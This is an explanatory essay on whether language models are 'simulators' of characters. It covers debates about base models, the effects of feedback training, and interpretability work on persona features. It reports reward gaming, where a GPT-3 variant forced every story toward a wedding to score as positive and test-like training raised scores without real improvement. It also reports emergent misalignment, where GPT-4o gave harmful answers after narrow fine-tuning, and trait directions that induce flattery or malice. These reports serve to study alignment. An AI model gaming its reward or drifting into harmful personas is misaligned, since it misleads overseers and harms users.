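Early users also knew that a text predictor gives poor answers when it plays a dull pupil, but that observation fell short of a theory. Janus quotes a person who had asked why discussions of AI alignment were so full of goals, deception and utility functions (numerical scores for how much an agent values each outcome) when they saw "none of these things" in GPT-3. The users of 2020 had examples that could have answered the question, but they mostly used them to get better stories and arithmetic.

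### Is "simulator" the right word?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the comments that the essay's core thesis is wrong and had led many people to confident mistakes. He cited an argument by Yudkowsky that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers and then the primes, such as "8633, 89, 97". The author only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a predictor sees 8633 first and must factor it to know that 89 comes next. For large primes, no author could factor the product, yet training still rewards any progress towards doing so.

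A model that only re-enacted the author's thinking would get stuck on such a page. Habryka expected imitation in general to take more than re-enacting someone's thinking. An actor who plays a Victorian doctor also thinks about the period and about which scenes will be difficult, which the doctor wouldn't do. A language model differs from a person far more than the actor differs from the doctor, so he thought its internal workings were unlikely to resemble the mind it was imitating.

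Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that the essay makes no claim about GPT's internal workings. On his reading, the growing text is the simulation and GPT is the rule that moves it forward, without consulting a small internal model of Earth for the next word. Habryka asked what such a loose sense of "simulator" predicts, since it would also fit AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. Steiner answered that if you gave AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, it would look for the best move rather than continue like Carlsen. A predictor trained on Carlsen's games would look for the move Carlsen would play, even if it were a mistake.

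That difference is testable, and the results with Codex and buggy code support the predictor view. Shah similarly suggested guessing what a base model will write by working out what real process most likely produced the text so far, then asking what that process would write next. He added that this is false if taken literally, since no prompt will make GPT factor a number that is too large for it. The view therefore works well as a description of what base models write, but it isn't evidence about how they do it. Steiner's reading no longer includes the claim that Habryka attacked.

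According to Habryka, some readers had concluded that language models could never outdo people at various tasks, since they only imitate people. Janus had argued the opposite, but used a poor example. This was the Decision Transformer, which learns from records of play in games and simulated robot tasks. Janus wrote that it did as well as the best comparable systems after learning from random play. People who had run it on random data replied that it reached only 4% of the performance it got from expert data, and Janus accepted the correction. The prime numbers are a better example of why training to predict can require more than any author could do. OpenAI's reasoning model solved a famous open problem in May 2026, so language models are clearly not limited to what people have already worked out, though that model had much more than training in prediction.

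### What happens when a model becomes an assistant

Developers trained later models first to predict text, then rewarded them for replies that people liked. The second stage weakens the argument about goals. The model is now scored on text it writes itself, so an early word can raise its score by making a better ending more likely. GPT-3's original training did not provide this incentive.

*Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives an extreme example. According to Janus, OpenAI once tried to make GPT-3 cheerful by rewarding text that a program rated as positive, and the model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. Sometimes the transition was natural, but once the model inserted a section break and began a new chapter at a wedding. A simulator in Janus's sense would instead continue each story in whatever direction its prompt suggested.

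Alexander also compared the older GPT-3 with a version trained on human feedback by asking each for a random number at the same temperature. The older model gave varied replies, including some odd failures. The newer one nearly always gave 63, assigning it a probability of 36%. When the request was worded differently, it settled on another number. No kind of author is known for answering 63, so it is hard to describe the change as selecting a new character from the training text.

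Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and warned that the line between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down" with further training. Shah also said the essay's view doesn't work for models trained on human feedback. Janus has since moved on to studying the personalities of chat models, which the original theory did not explain.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that something like a character survives inside these models. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had chat models answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to show a trait, such as flattery or malice, and once with instructions to avoid it. They averaged the model's internal numbers over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

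trait direction = average with the trait − average without it

Adding this difference to the model's internal numbers as it wrote made the trait appear without any instruction. The same direction also helped predict how fine-tuning would change a model's behavior.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe a related effect in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field, the model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared its internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that had become stronger. In ordinary text, this feature responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them.

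The result looks similar to what Codex did with buggy examples. Bad advice about cars is more likely to come from someone who gives bad advice in general, and the model shifted towards that sort of speaker. But the two experiments show only that models have internal features for traits and that these features affect what they write. A system with a settled personality of its own would presumably have them too, so they don't show that the assistant is only a role.

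In 2026 Anthropic researchers proposed a "persona selection model", in which a language model learns to write many characters by predicting text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They left open how much of an assistant's behavior this character explains. On this view, SantaBot's sour temper and a modern chatbot's politeness both come from selecting one of the characters the model can write. Latitude did this with examples in the prompt, while Anthropic does it by changing the model's parameters.

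If that is right, training an AI on stories about well-behaved AIs should improve its behavior by changing what sort of character an AI assistant is likely to be. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on such stories, and its behavior improved. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have also helped, as did practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled a test raised the score on that test but did not improve behavior in separate audits. These results fit the idea that training selects a character, but the stories may also have taught the model what its developers wanted, which a system without any characters could learn too.

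Other attempts have been less successful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. If training had selected one complete character, a change to that character should affect Claude's behavior in every context. Narrow changes suggest either a collection of separate habits or several slightly different assistants, with the context still determining which one responds.
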